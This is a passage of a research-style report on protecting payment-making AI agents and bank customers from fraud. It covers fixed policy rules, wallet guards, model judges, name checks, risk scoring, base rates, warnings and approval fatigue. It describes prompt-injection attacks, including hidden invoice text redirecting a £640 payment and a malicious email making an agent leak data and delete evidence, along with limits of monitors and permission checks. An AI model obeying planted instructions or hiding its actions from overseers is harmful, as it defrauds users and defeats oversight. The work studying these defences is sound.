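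Some tasks do not suit the design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that an agent cannot plan in advance if the steps are in untrusted material, as when a user asks it to follow the instructions in an email. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, notes that CaMeL assumes the user's request is trustworthy and the policies are correct. It also notes that a series of individually permitted steps may still cause harm.

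CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, as the program runs. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore built an extension that checks the whole program before it starts. It can enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If a program breaks a rule, the extension identifies the sequence of steps responsible and prompts the model to write a new program. It handles loops conservatively, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

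One of its example rules allows a payment only if neither the recipient nor the amount came from an untrusted source. This would stop the invoice fraud, but it would also stop many ordinary bill payments. In AgentDojo's bill task, which *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reproduces, the user asks the agent to pay a December bill, and the account number appears only in the bill. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) gives a similar example of a payment that a defense should allow. The user asks the agent to read a file and pay the electricity bill in it, so both the amount and the account have to come from the file.

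Designers can relax the rule, but then it protects less. In *Environment Steering* (2026), when the user has not named an account, the rule requires only that the account appear in a bill the agent fetched. This prevents the agent from paying an account mentioned in an unrelated email, but it does not help if the fraudster wrote the bill or added a line to it. Agent-Sentry instead has a model check whether the file gives the agent orders or just describes a bill. A forged bill with no orders in it would look normal to the model.

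### What a fixed rule cannot tell apart

The general limit is easy to state. A fixed rule makes its decision from certain information about an action, which might include the tool, the amount, the recipient, the company's records and the tags on each value. Write *v*(*a*) for the information that the rule uses about action *a*, and *R* for the rule. If an honest action *h* and a fraudulent action *f* produce the same information, the rule must treat them in the same way:

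if *v*(*h*) = *v*(*f*), then *R*(*v*(*h*)) = *R*(*v*(*f*))

For example, suppose that 100 messages announce new bank details for suppliers, and two are forgeries, but the information a rule can use is the same for all 100. Each message, if accepted, leads to a payment of £640. A rule that accepts them all loses £1,280, while one that rejects them all leaves 98 real suppliers waiting for their money. A more complex rule can't do better if it uses the same information.

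Supporters of capability security reasonably reply that a more detailed rule might distinguish the honest action from the fraudulent one, for example by comparing the new account with the one on file, or the invoice with a purchase order. They are right whenever the business already has the fact needed to tell them apart, in a place where the fraudster cannot change it. This is true of much within-permission harm, including the £640 fraud against an existing supplier.

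Fixed rules fail when the fact they need exists only in untrusted material. For example, a business has no account on file for a new supplier, so every copy of the account number it has came from the supplier's own messages or from someone pretending to be the supplier. A rule can refuse all such numbers or accept some of them, but it cannot check whether they are right. Aljumaily and colleagues list genuine values that originate in untrusted data among the cases where fixed enforcement does not help.

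Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument applies most directly here. A person or model that sees only the same message would have the same problem as a fixed rule, so the business needs a check through a separate channel or the receiving bank's record of who owns the account.

The harm from the remaining failures depends on what the agent does. In simulations by Aljumaily and colleagues, a completely compromised model could still take unauthorized actions in 23% of cases under the narrowest permissions. Average harm was only 0.69 on a scale of 10, because the remaining attacks used tools that the researchers rated as less dangerous, such as writing a file. An invoice agent's remaining failures could do more harm, because it must be able to send money.

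### Wallet guards and model judges

Crypto wallets are a demanding test of fixed rules because an agent that controls one can send money to anyone and usually cannot get it back. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) presents a guard that holds the wallet's signing key, so the agent can only propose transactions.

The guard first simulates a proposed transaction on a copy of the blockchain and records its effects, such as changes in balances and in who may spend the wallet's money. It then uses a solver, a program that can prove logical statements, to check that these effects satisfy the owner's policy at every price within 0.5% of the current one. The policy allows direct payments only to approved recipients and limits how much value the wallet may lose on a trade. Finally, the guard adds conditions to the transaction, and the wallet cancels it if the actual result does not meet them.

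The conditions matter because circumstances can change after the guard checks a payment. In one of Ghosh's attacks, the agent pays a real supplier in a token whose transfer fee is initially zero. The attacker, who controls the token, raises the fee to between 30% and 90% before the payment goes through and collects the fee. The wallet sends exactly the amount the guard checked, but the supplier receives much less. A condition on the amount received stopped this attack in all ten tests.

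Ghosh ran 260 scenarios, of which 140 were harmful and 120 were honest.

| Guard | Harmful scenarios prevented | Honest scenarios allowed |
|---|---|---|
| List of allowed contracts and recipients | 71.4% | 83.3% |
| Simulation and policy check, no final conditions | 57.9% | 97.5% |
| Full guard | 93.6% | 97.5% |

Ghosh designed both the attacks and the guard, so the percentages don't predict how well the guard would protect real wallets. The differences between types of attack are more informative, especially when the guard is compared with a model judge. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, was given the user's task and a readable version of each transaction, and had to allow or deny the transaction. On 60 of the harmful scenarios, the judge prevented 58.3% and the full guard prevented 93.3%.

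Fixed rules had the clearest advantage when the right answer was on a list. In five scenarios, the agent tried to pay a supplier's invoice to the attacker. The list of approved recipients stopped all five payments, while the judge stopped three. The judge did better at recognizing risk. It objected to all five large trades that set no minimum price, before any attacker had exploited them, while the list of allowed contracts stopped none. But the judge also rejected every harmless trade of the same kind.

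More information did not always help the judge. It approved two of five transactions with a contract that the attacker later altered, but approved all five when it also received the simulation results. The simulation had shown nothing wrong because the attacker had not yet changed the contract.

A fake bridge illustrates the limit from the previous section. A bridge takes assets on one blockchain and delivers them on another. The judge approved every deposit into the fake bridge because the transaction looked just like a deposit into a real one. The guard blocked every deposit, but Ghosh notes that it would block deposits into a real bridge too, since both take money and return nothing immediately. To use a real bridge, the owner has to put it on an approved list, and the protection then depends on the list being accurate.

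Someone must also write these rules correctly. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another system of fixed checks, notes that a rule can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. In its tests, a language model judged actions well when given organized facts, an explicit policy and a fixed form for its answer. This gives some support for using models to help interpret policies, as long as people can still read and test the resulting rules.

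*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the most reliable systems require rules in specialized languages that only programmers or administrators can write. Rules that ordinary users write in plain English usually work only if the model follows them. A small business owner could therefore set a reliable £1,000 cap if the payment company offers that setting, but may have no reliable way to add a rule the company did not anticipate. Fixed rules also become outdated as an agent gains new tools.

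### Limiting the loss from a successful deception

Even if some deceptions will always get past the rules, the owner can limit the damage each one can do. OpenAI reaches this conclusion by comparing prompt injection to social engineering, the manipulation of people. Many companies sell filters that try to catch malicious text before an agent reads it. OpenAI argues that these filters usually miss well-developed attacks, because recognizing one is as hard as recognizing a lie, often without the necessary context.

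In OpenAI's example of a customer service worker, software limits how much the worker can refund to any customer and flags likely phishing emails. A customer who lies about a missing refund may still get money, but only up to the limit.

OpenAI also describes attacks in terms of a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. A designer who cannot secure every source can still add controls at the sinks. In ChatGPT, for example, software checks whether the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to an outside party. If so, the software either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

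The comparison is based on experience with people and doesn't measure how much money such limits save. Ghosh's experiments directly tested one such limit. An attacker who knew the guard's rules set up a trading service that paid slightly less than a fair price, and the agent made 20 to 30 trades there. Each trade lost about 1.8% of its value, within the 3% that the policy allowed for ordinary trading costs. The guard failed to prevent the theft in nine of ten tests. But it also capped total losses at $5,000 per session, which limited the attacker's take to between $4,530 and $4,760. Without the guard, the attacker took between $5,700 and $10,800.

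The budget applies to one session, so an attacker who returns in the next session can take more. It also counts ordinary fees and trading costs as losses. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 honest transactions each. In three of them, the agent used up the budget after 23 to 31 transactions, which led the guard to refuse nine honest transactions.

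## Can a bank recognize a payment its customer was tricked into making?

A spending limit reduces the loss from fraud without identifying which payments are fraudulent. Banks also try to spot those payments before sending the money. They can look up who owns an account and compare each payment with millions of others, so they have more information than an agent reading an invoice. They still miss a lot of fraud, and because fraud is rare, even an accurate detector can raise far more false alarms than correct ones.

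### What authentication proves

EU rules require banks to use strong customer authentication (SCA) for most electronic payments. Customers prove who they are in at least two independent ways, such as a password and a code on their phone. For online payments, the code works only for the amount and recipient the customer entered, so a thief who intercepts it can't use it to pay someone else.

In APP fraud, the customer enters the fraudster's account. The code then proves that the right person ordered exactly this payment, which is true.

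In 2024, card payments within the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) had about twice the fraud rate without SCA as with it, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB). Credit transfers, which move money directly from one bank account to another, had a higher fraud rate with SCA than without it. The EBA and ECB don't conclude that SCA makes transfers less safe. Banks tend to use it for larger and riskier transfers, and often skip it for those that rarely attract fraud, such as transfers between a customer's own accounts.

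Manipulation of the payer accounted for 74% of credit-transfer fraud by value in 2024, up from 65% in 2023. The EBA (2025) still considers SCA effective against the frauds that dominated when the EU introduced it, but expects payer manipulation to require new measures. In Ireland, about half of electronic payment fraud by value in 2023 had passed SCA, according to figures from the Central Bank of Ireland (2025).

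Customers can also use SCA once to put a payee on a trusted list, and the bank may then skip SCA for payments to that payee. The EBA and ECB found a higher fraud rate on these transfers than on credit transfers in general, although both rates were tiny. The trusted list has the same weakness as the supplier's locked bank details in the invoice example.

### Redirected payments and dishonest recipients

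In some APP frauds, such as the £640 invoice, the victim means to pay a real supplier, relative or bank, but the fraudster redirects the money to a different account. In others, the victim pays the person they meant to pay, but that person is lying, like a seller who never ships the goods or a broker whose investment doesn't exist.

In a redirected payment, the bank can look for a mismatch between the account's owner and the person the victim meant to pay. A payment to a dishonest seller may contain no mismatch, because the seller's name, account and invoice can all be genuine while the seller lies about what they will do next.

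UK banks sort APP fraud into eight categories. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) judged that checking the account holder's name could help with four of them: impersonation of police or bank staff, other impersonation, invoice and mandate scams, and "CEO fraud", in which the fraudster poses as the victim's boss. These four categories accounted for about half of losses in 2021. The share is probably lower now, given the recent shift away from invoice scams.

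### How Confirmation of Payee works

Confirmation of Payee is the UK's name-checking service. Australia has a service of the same name, and *IBAN-name check* (2023), a white paper from the consultancy Strategy&, describes similar services in other European countries. They all follow much the same steps.

1. The payer enters the recipient's name and account number.
2. The payer's bank sends both to the recipient's bank, often through a central service.
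3. The recipient's bank compares the name with the one on the account and returns a match, a close match or no match. Sometimes it can't perform the check.
4. The payer's bank displays the result. In Australia, a customer who types "John Smyth" for "John Smith" sees the correct name, according to Australian Payments Plus' *Banks hit major milestones as scam-fighting technology stops thousands of risky transfers* (2026). If the name of an individual doesn't match at all, the customer gets a warning, but the real name stays hidden for privacy.
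5. The payer decides whether to continue. In all the services Strategy& examined, the payer could go ahead whatever the result.

For the £640 invoice, the payer enters the supplier's name with the fraudster's account number. The check should return "no match" because it compares the name with the receiving bank's records, which a forged invoice can't change.

Fraudsters can get around the check in several ways. The Payment Systems Regulator reported in 2021 that some manipulated victims into ignoring the warning, while others told victims that their new "safe account" was at a bank that didn't yet offer the check. A fraudster can invent a company and open an account in its name, so that the check finds a match.

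The check does sometimes expose a dishonest recipient. A customer of a bank in Newcastle, Australia, was about to send $6,000 to a business that looked legitimate, but the account details didn't match. Branch staff suggested verifying the business's registration and insurance, and by the next day the customer had confirmed that it was a scam. The check helped because the fraudster had made the mistake of using an account in another name.

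### How much fraud name checks prevent

The UK's six largest banking groups had all introduced the check by July 2020. The Payment Systems Regulator then looked at the types of fraud that a name check could catch. Among payments sent by those groups' customers, it compared fraudulent payments received by banks that had the check with those received by banks that didn't.

| Period | Effect on value of fraud | Effect on number of frauds |
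|---|---|---|
| Q3 2020 to Q3 2021 | −10% | −35% |
| Q3 2020 to Q4 2021 | −17% | −43% |
| Q3 2020 to Q1 2022 | −16% | −21% |
| Q3 2020 to Q2 2022 | No discernible effect | No discernible effect |

The regulator warned that fraudsters adapt and that the check's effect is hard to separate from the effects of other changes in banks' controls. This comparison also overstates the check's benefit when fraud moves between banks. If £1 million of fraud moves from banks with the check to banks without it, the gap between the two groups widens even though victims lose as much as before. Fraud did move to banks without the check, which handled less than 5% of transactions on Faster Payments, the UK's instant payment system, but received 15% to 20% of the relevant fraud by value.

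Many victims also paid despite a warning. Strategy&, citing the regulator's data, reports that more than 25% of relevant fraud attempts still succeeded after a "no match" result. In 2021, The Independent reported that the regulator had found scams that continued after such a warning were becoming less common.

The most impressive figure comes from the Netherlands, where the number of fraudulent domestic transfers fell by 81% after banks introduced name checks, according to a European Parliament question quoted by Strategy&. According to the same question, Dutch banks also saw a "massive increase" in fraudulent transfers to accounts elsewhere in Europe, so the 81% overstates the reduction in total fraud.

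The evidence that name checks reduce honest mistakes is stronger. Accidentally misdirected payments in the UK fell by 35% in the first year, and unlike fraudsters, people who mistype payment details don't adapt to get around the check.

Coverage is now much wider. The UK service covers more than 99% of Faster Payments and performs over 2 million checks a day, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*. *IBAN-Name Check*, a guide from the Dutch payments association Betaalvereniging, says banks across Europe have had to make similar checks since October 2025. Fraudsters therefore have fewer unprotected banks to move to, which could make the check more effective than it was in 2022. But the regulator does not estimate how much fraud the wider service prevents, and the consultancy Frontier Economics left name checks out of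 its 2026 evaluation of the UK's APP fraud policies.

### Risk scoring

A name check uses a single fact, whereas risk scoring combines many. Software estimates how likely each payment is to be fraudulent, typically using a model trained on past payments, and the bank acts on those that score above a threshold. The signals fall into three broad groups:

- **The payer's history.** A payment looks riskier if its amount, time or place is unusual for this customer.
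- **The recipient's account.** Warning signs include a recently opened account, a recipient this customer has never paid, and earlier fraud reports.
- **Behavior during the payment.** The customer may hesitate for a long time, be on a phone call, or have software running that lets someone else control the device.

The receiving bank has information that the sending bank lacks. Suppose a student's account, opened three weeks ago, receives £640 from a small business, £900 from a retired teacher and £750 from a dentist in one morning, and passes each sum on within minutes. This is a typical pattern for a mule account, which Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) defines as one used to receive or move the proceeds of crime. Each sender's bank has a record of only one payment, which may look ordinary, while the receiving bank has a record of all three. But the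 receiving bank doesn't know that the teacher has never sent so much before, or was on the phone while paying.

Banks can therefore do better by sharing what they know. In 2022 the Payment Systems Regulator said provisional results from a UK project to share this information were positive, but it gave no figures. Some respondents to its consultation thought sharing it would prevent more fraud than extending name checks to more banks.

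There is little public evidence on how well scoring works, since banks have good reason to keep their methods from fraudsters. DNB, the Dutch central bank, acknowledges that software and staff who look for suspicious patterns can't always prevent a loss. The EBA and ECB provide one indirect measure. A payment firm with low fraud rates may skip SCA for a remote payment of up to €500 if it analyses the payment and judges the risk to be low. In 2024, remote e-money payments (those made from a stored balance such as a prepaid wallet) that skipped SCA for this reason had a fraud rate of 0.142% by value, compared with 0.020% for all remote e-money payments.

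The figures show that fraudsters can get past a risk score often enough to make it a poor replacement for other checks. They don't prove that the scores pick out the wrong payments, because a stolen password is easier to use without a second authentication step, and fraudsters may deliberately make payments that qualify for the exemption. Most e-money fraud also involves a thief placing the order, rather than a deceived customer.

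### The base-rate problem

Suppose 100 of a bank's next million payments are fraudulent. Its detector catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments.

- Of the 100 frauds, it flags 90.
- Of the 999,900 honest payments, it flags 9,999.

The bank gets 10,089 alarms, of which only 90, or about one in 112, are true. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *t* the share of frauds the detector catches and *f* the share of honest payments it wrongly flags, then

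share of alarms that are true = *tb* / (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When *b* is very small, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Catching all 100 frauds would add only ten true alarms, while cutting *f* by 90% would remove about 9,000 false ones.

| Honest payments wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
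| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The rate of 100 in a million is realistic. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) reports that fraud affects about one payment in 10,000. That figure covers every type of payment, including cards. Fraud is rarer among credit transfers, which makes it harder to detect. The EBA and ECB put it at 0.002% of EEA credit transfers by number, or 20 in a million. In a million such transfers, the same detector would produce 18 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Recorded rates are too low, since the Irish central bank found that 38% of fraud victims never report it to anyone, but doubling the rate would still leave hundreds of false alarms for each true one.

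Name checks have the same problem. Providers told Strategy& that between 0.5% and 14% of checks return "no match", depending on the region. Even at 0.5%, a million checks produce 5,000 mismatches. Many are harmless, caused by bad misspellings, joint accounts, or payers entering the name of someone who manages the account for its owner.

Australian Payments Plus' *Businesses come on board as Confirmation of Payee enters its second year* (2026) reports that customers of one financial institution abandoned more than 570,000 payments after a "no match" result. Just over 10,000 of those payments, less than 2%, were going to accounts on a national list of suspect accounts. Some of the others may have been going to fraudsters who weren't yet on the list, or to the wrong account by mistake, so they can't all be counted as false alarms. But many were probably honest payments that customers had to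 correct or make another way.

Combining signals helps if they are wrong about different payments. Suppose the bank adds a second detector with the same error rates and acts only when both flag a payment. If their errors are independent, they both flag 81 frauds and about 100 honest payments, so about 45% of the payments flagged by both are fraud. In practice, errors overlap. A customer's first payment to a new builder is unusual in size, in recipient and perhaps in how long the customer hesitates, all for the same innocent reason. Information from the receiving bank is valuable partly because it is less likely to be wrong about the same payments as the sending bank's information.

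A bank can accept more false alarms if an alarm only displays a brief message than if it blocks the payment. An honest customer loses a few seconds reading the message, but could lose a house purchase if the payment is blocked.

### When the payer is an agent

If the small business's agent sends the £640, the bank has only some of the signals it relies on to recognize the fraud.

| Signal | With a human payer | With an agent |
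|---|---|---|
| Recipient account's age and history | Available to the receiving bank | Unchanged |
| Name match | Shown to the payer | Available if the payment software requests it |
| Payer's past payments | Often irregular | Available, and often more regular |
| Hesitation | Can suggest doubt or coaching | Lost |
| Phone call in progress | Can suggest coaching | Lost |
| Device and location | Can reveal a thief | Mostly uninformative, since the agent runs on a server |
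| Record of what the payer read | Rarely exists | Can be complete |

The history of the student's account is equally suspicious no matter who sends the money. The business's payment history may be more useful than a person's, because an agent that pays the same suppliers every month creates a regular pattern, and a payment to a new account stands out from it. This only helps if the business rarely has a legitimate reason to pay a new account.

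Betaalvereniging describes the European name check as taking place while the payer enters a transfer in a banking app or website, and an agent may use neither. But some banks offer a version for software. ABN AMRO, a Dutch bank, told Strategy& that business customers can pay to check names before submitting a batch of transfers. An agent's owner would have to make sure that the agent's payments go through such a check.

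The software should also take the supplier's name from the company's records. If the model supplies the name, the hidden text could cause it to enter the name of the mule account's owner, and the check would return a match. With the name from the records, the check on the £640 payment returns "no match", and software outside the model can stop the payment regardless of what is in the invoice. For a supplier the business has never paid, both the name and the account number come from the invoice. The check can then catch a criminal impersonating a known firm, but not one who has invented a firm and opened an account for it.

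Hesitation is informative when the payer is a person. Australian Payments Plus reports that customers spend about three times as long on a "no match" result as on a match. An agent's response time, by contrast, depends mostly on how much text it processes and how busy the servers are. A fraudster also doesn't need to keep an agent on the phone, because the invoice already contains the text meant to persuade it.

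However, that text leaves a record. A bank almost never has a transcript of what a fraudster told its customer, but an agent's log can contain the full invoice, including the white-on-white line, and every tool call that followed. The agent's owner or the company that runs it would normally have this log, not the bank, and may not want to share it because it also includes the rest of the business's mail. Detection from logs is therefore more likely on the payer's side than at the bank.

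The owner has far fewer payments to monitor than the bank. An agent that makes 30 payments a day makes about 600 in a month of 20 working days. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the owner has a manageable six false alarms a month to investigate. But if one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, fraud occurs only about once every 17 months, after roughly 100 false alarms. If criminals begin to target agents and one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, about 8% of alarms are for real fraud.

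### Tests on agents' logs

Researchers have begun to build detectors for agents' logs. One of the strongest results comes from *DriftNet* (2026), a model that detects from a log of tool calls whether planted text took control of the agent. It also labels each step to show where the text entered and which later actions it controlled, so that a person can see what to undo. It identified the exact points of entry in 98.7% of attacked runs. It raised no alarm on 218 runs in which the agent read planted text but resisted it, and wrongly flagged 2.9% of honest runs that were hard to tell apart from attacks.

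Its overall F1 score was 0.983. F1 combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are true, and a perfect score is 1. The second share depends on how common attacks are, so F1 does too. For example, a detector that catches 98% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of honest runs has an F1 of 0.98 when half the runs are attacks, but about 0.01 when one run in 10,000 is an attack.

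The false-alarm figures are more useful than F1, but they don't establish how DriftNet would perform in a business. The 2.9% figure probably overstates the rate for ordinary work, since most honest runs are easier than hard negatives. No false alarms in 218 runs is encouraging, but a sample of that size can't rule out a true rate of around 1%, the rate that overwhelmed the bank in the worked example.

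Other detectors have practical limits. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reviews several, including MindGuard, which detects tampered tools with 94% to 99% average precision but needs access to the model's internal workings. A business that rents a commercial model doesn't have that access. *TraceAegis* (2025) compares an agent's actions with templates of normal behavior and reaches an F1 above 0.94, but someone has to prepare labeled templates for each kind of task.

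Detection also depends on what counts as an anomaly. *TrajAD* (2026) found that general-purpose models struggle to tell abnormal runs from normal ones, and that a model trained for the task does better. The abnormal runs were altered versions of correct ones, and the problems described include invalid tool inputs, endless loops and redundant steps. The fraudulent £640 payment has none of these problems, because the agent opens an invoice and pays it using the usual tools in the usual order.

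A detector that reads the log's content could still find the hidden instruction. If the fraudster leaves out the instruction and just prints a new account number on the invoice, the log may contain nothing suspicious, and the clearest remaining evidence is the name on the receiving account.

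## Do warnings and confirmation requests work?

Most payments that a bank's software flags are legitimate, so banks often show a warning in the app and let the customer decide whether to go ahead. Many agents similarly ask the user to approve a risky action before taking it. In both cases the outcome depends on a person who is usually busy with something else and may already believe the fraudster.

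### Eight versions of a banking app

*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) tested warnings on UK adults who used a simulated banking app. The Open Banking Implementation Entity, which set the technical standards for open banking in the UK, commissioned and funded the work.

Each participant received three payment requests: an invoice for remodelling a kitchen, a price for a laptop on Facebook Marketplace, and a demand for overdue tax. One was fraudulent and contained clues, such as awkward wording or a sender's address that didn't fit the message. Participants earned half the value of each honest payment they made, lost the full value of a fraudulent payment they made, and lost a stated sum if they cancelled an honest one. Every £1,000 in the survey was worth £1 in real money. In all, 8,958 people completed the three tasks.

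The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of eight versions of the app. The standard version had warnings like those UK banks already used. The others combined three changes:

- **Risk-based warnings.** The app asked extra questions about the payment and displayed warnings mainly when it rated the payment as risky.
- **Messages about loss and social norms.** These emphasized, for example, how much money the customer could lose.
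- **Clear ways out.** Prominent buttons let the customer cancel the payment, save it for later or call the bank.

| Version of the app | Paid the fraudster | Honest payments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard warnings | 22% | 57% |
| Standard + messages | 18% | 51% |
| Standard + buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Standard + messages + buttons | 8% | 37% |
| Risk-based warnings | 23% | 65% |
| Risk-based + messages | 22% | 67% |
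| Risk-based + buttons | 4% | 50% |
| Risk-based + messages + buttons | 6% | 49% |

Risk-based warnings with buttons made people 81% less likely to fall for the fraud. Honest payments fell by about 12%, from 57% to 50%.

Adding messages about loss and social norms to the standard app cut fraud by only 18%. The messages no longer had a significant effect when the fraud was the third task, perhaps because people had stopped paying attention to them. Risk-based warnings and buttons worked in both positions, reducing fraud from 27% to 5% when it was the first task and from 18% to 1% when it was the third.

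Risk-based warnings alone did not reduce fraud, but they increased honest payments, probably because the app stopped displaying unnecessary warnings. Akesson and colleagues suggest that some customers distrust a request but need an easy way to stop. Saving a payment for later also removes the time pressure that fraudsters rely on, although the experiment can't separate the effects of postponing and cancelling.

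The kitchen invoice task is the most similar of the three to the £640 fraud. In that task, the best version cut fraudulent payments from 16% to 3%, while honest payments rose by about five percentage points. With the same version, honest payments fell by 13 points in both the laptop and tax tasks.

The researchers also gave some people in the risk-based groups a less accurate app, which flagged some honest payments as risky. These false alarms had no significant effect on fraud but reduced honest payments by about three points.

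### What a simulated app cannot show

Three payments are too few to show how people respond to years of false alarms. One payment in three was fraudulent, so even an app that flagged everything would have been right a third of the time, whereas a real bank's alarms may be right less than one time in a hundred. Neither version of the simulated risk rating missed a fraud, an advantage no bank has, although the less accurate version did raise false alarms.

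Participants knew from the start that some payments might not be legitimate, and even with the standard app they completed only 57% of the legitimate ones, a rate that real bank customers would not tolerate. Akesson and colleagues note that this suspicion may have exaggerated the harm to legitimate payments. It may also have made participants more likely to cancel the fraudulent one.

The stakes were small, since losing £640 in the survey cost participants 64p. There was also no fraudster on the phone to explain why the customer should ignore the warning, because the researchers chose frauds that they could reproduce without a live conversation.

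Many people also dropped out, with just over half of the 15,888 recruits completing all three tasks. Those who finished had similar ages, incomes and banking habits across the eight versions, so dropouts probably don't explain the differences between versions. The experiment is good evidence that an easy way to back out works better than a message about losses, but the 81% is a poor estimate of how much fraud a bank would prevent.

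### Tips, habit and coaching

A warning can also reduce fraud just by making people suspicious of everything. In *Can you spot a scam?*, Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023) chose 12 real text messages that were hard to classify and asked 1,000 people in Kenya which were scams. After the first six messages, half the participants received common tips, such as looking for spelling mistakes, unknown senders, shortened links and requests for a PIN.

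The tips increased the share of scams people recognized by eight percentage points, from about 69%, but reduced the share of genuine messages they recognized by seven to nine points, from about 71%. Overall accuracy did not clearly improve, although people became more confident in their answers. Paying participants for correct answers made no difference.

The tips made people worse at recognizing only two of the four genuine messages, the two that had features the tips warned about. Banks could therefore make such tips more useful by keeping shortened links and similar features out of their own messages. The tips also helped people recognize a scam that had none of the listed features, which suggests that they made people more cautious in general. This is weak evidence, because the study included only one such scam.

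Two-thirds of the messages in the study were scams, which made the tips look more useful. Extra suspicion does more harm when most messages are genuine, though everyday genuine messages are probably easier to recognize than those in the study.

*A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024), a committee report published by the US Federal Trade Commission, concludes that warnings at the moment of decision often fail. It describes strong evidence that people get used to warnings and stop complying, even with new warnings that resemble ones they have seen elsewhere. Stress and heavy workloads also reduce compliance. Some victims who bought gift cards for scammers had seen warnings posted in the shop, but the scammers had coached them to ignore the warnings.

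People also forget what they have learned. In one study the FTC review describes, short online lessons about investment fraud still helped after three months, but only if people had received a reminder. After six months the benefit was gone. The committee found little research that directly tested scam warnings, so it drew on research in areas such as health messaging. In one of the more encouraging field tests, people who had learned about scammers' tactics and the value of delaying a decision were much less likely to respond to a fraudulent offer.

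A trial by the Central Bank of Ireland could help show which kind of warning works. *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App* (Gulesci, 2024) is the registered plan for comparing general tips, tips about the specific type of fraud, and a visual warning with an ordinary payment screen, using 3,000 people. The registry entry contains no results, but it was last updated in January 2025, and the trial was due to end that May.

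### Warnings addressed to the model

With an agent, a warning can go to the model or to the user. A warning to the model is text added to the material it reads. This doesn't interrupt anybody, but the model has to interpret the warning along with the attacker's text.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such warning in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Separate software scans web pages, files and other material before the model reads them. If something looks like an attempt to take control of the model, the software adds a note instructing the model to treat the material as suspect and keep to what the user asked for. Like a bank's risk-based warning, the note appears only when something looks wrong, so both depend on the check that triggers them. A forged invoice with no hidden instruction might not trigger the note.

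There is little evidence on how much these notes add. Aljumaily and colleagues tested a permanent warning on two small, old models, and it clearly helped only the larger one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more recent test in which an outside company, Trajectory Labs, attempted 720 attacks. None succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 when the scan and a second automated check were both on.

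However, only about one attempt in 1,100 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without those safeguards. The warning therefore had almost no room to lower the success rate, and the test didn't separate its effect from that of the second check. Trajectory Labs had also optimized the attacks against an older model, so the result doesn't show how well the warning would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

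### Approval fatigue

A confirmation request pauses the agent until the user answers. In principle, this is stronger than a warning to the model, because the user may have information the model lacks, such as whether a supplier really has changed banks. But people who receive too many requests stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem security researchers call approval fatigue.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests, up from the 93% it reported earlier. Most of the requests are for harmless commands, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. They also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting a task, so they do read some requests. But a rejected plan may only mean that the user wanted the work done differently, so the rejections are better evidence that users pay attention than that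 they can spot danger.

Anthropic also tested whether people reject dangerous permission requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, which replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Only 13.6% rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

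Anthropic published the study to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a destructive command could not harm their own projects, so they might have been more careful at their own company. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

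Many users avoid the requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the file contains.

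### Do people notice a manipulated agent?

People can miss a manipulation even when they have had only a few tasks, so fatigue isn't the only problem. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people each do three tasks with an agent that the researchers had secretly manipulated. In one task, hidden text in a CV led the agent to favor one job candidate. In another, a malicious email made the agent leak private information and then delete the evidence.

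The researchers compared three kinds of warning and later asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual. They counted "unsure" as noticing.

| Warning | Noticed something |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A small reminder with every reply | 20% |
| An alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious | 25% |

Of those who saw only the notice at the start, 2.7% correctly described the attack. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so the percentages may not be exact, but all three rates are low.

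The alerts worked much better when people could easily check the problem. For a badly written cover letter, an alert raised the share of people who noticed the problem from 6.3% to 40%. For a travel booking with an inflated price, it raised the share only from 7.9% to 15%, because checking meant comparing itineraries. Some people who missed the attack trusted the agent more after seeing warnings, which they took as a sign that the system was protecting them.

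A supervisor's confidence is also a poor guide to whether an agent's work is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty work with no visible error. Those who missed the faults were often highly confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't reveal the problem, and others found evidence of it but misread it.

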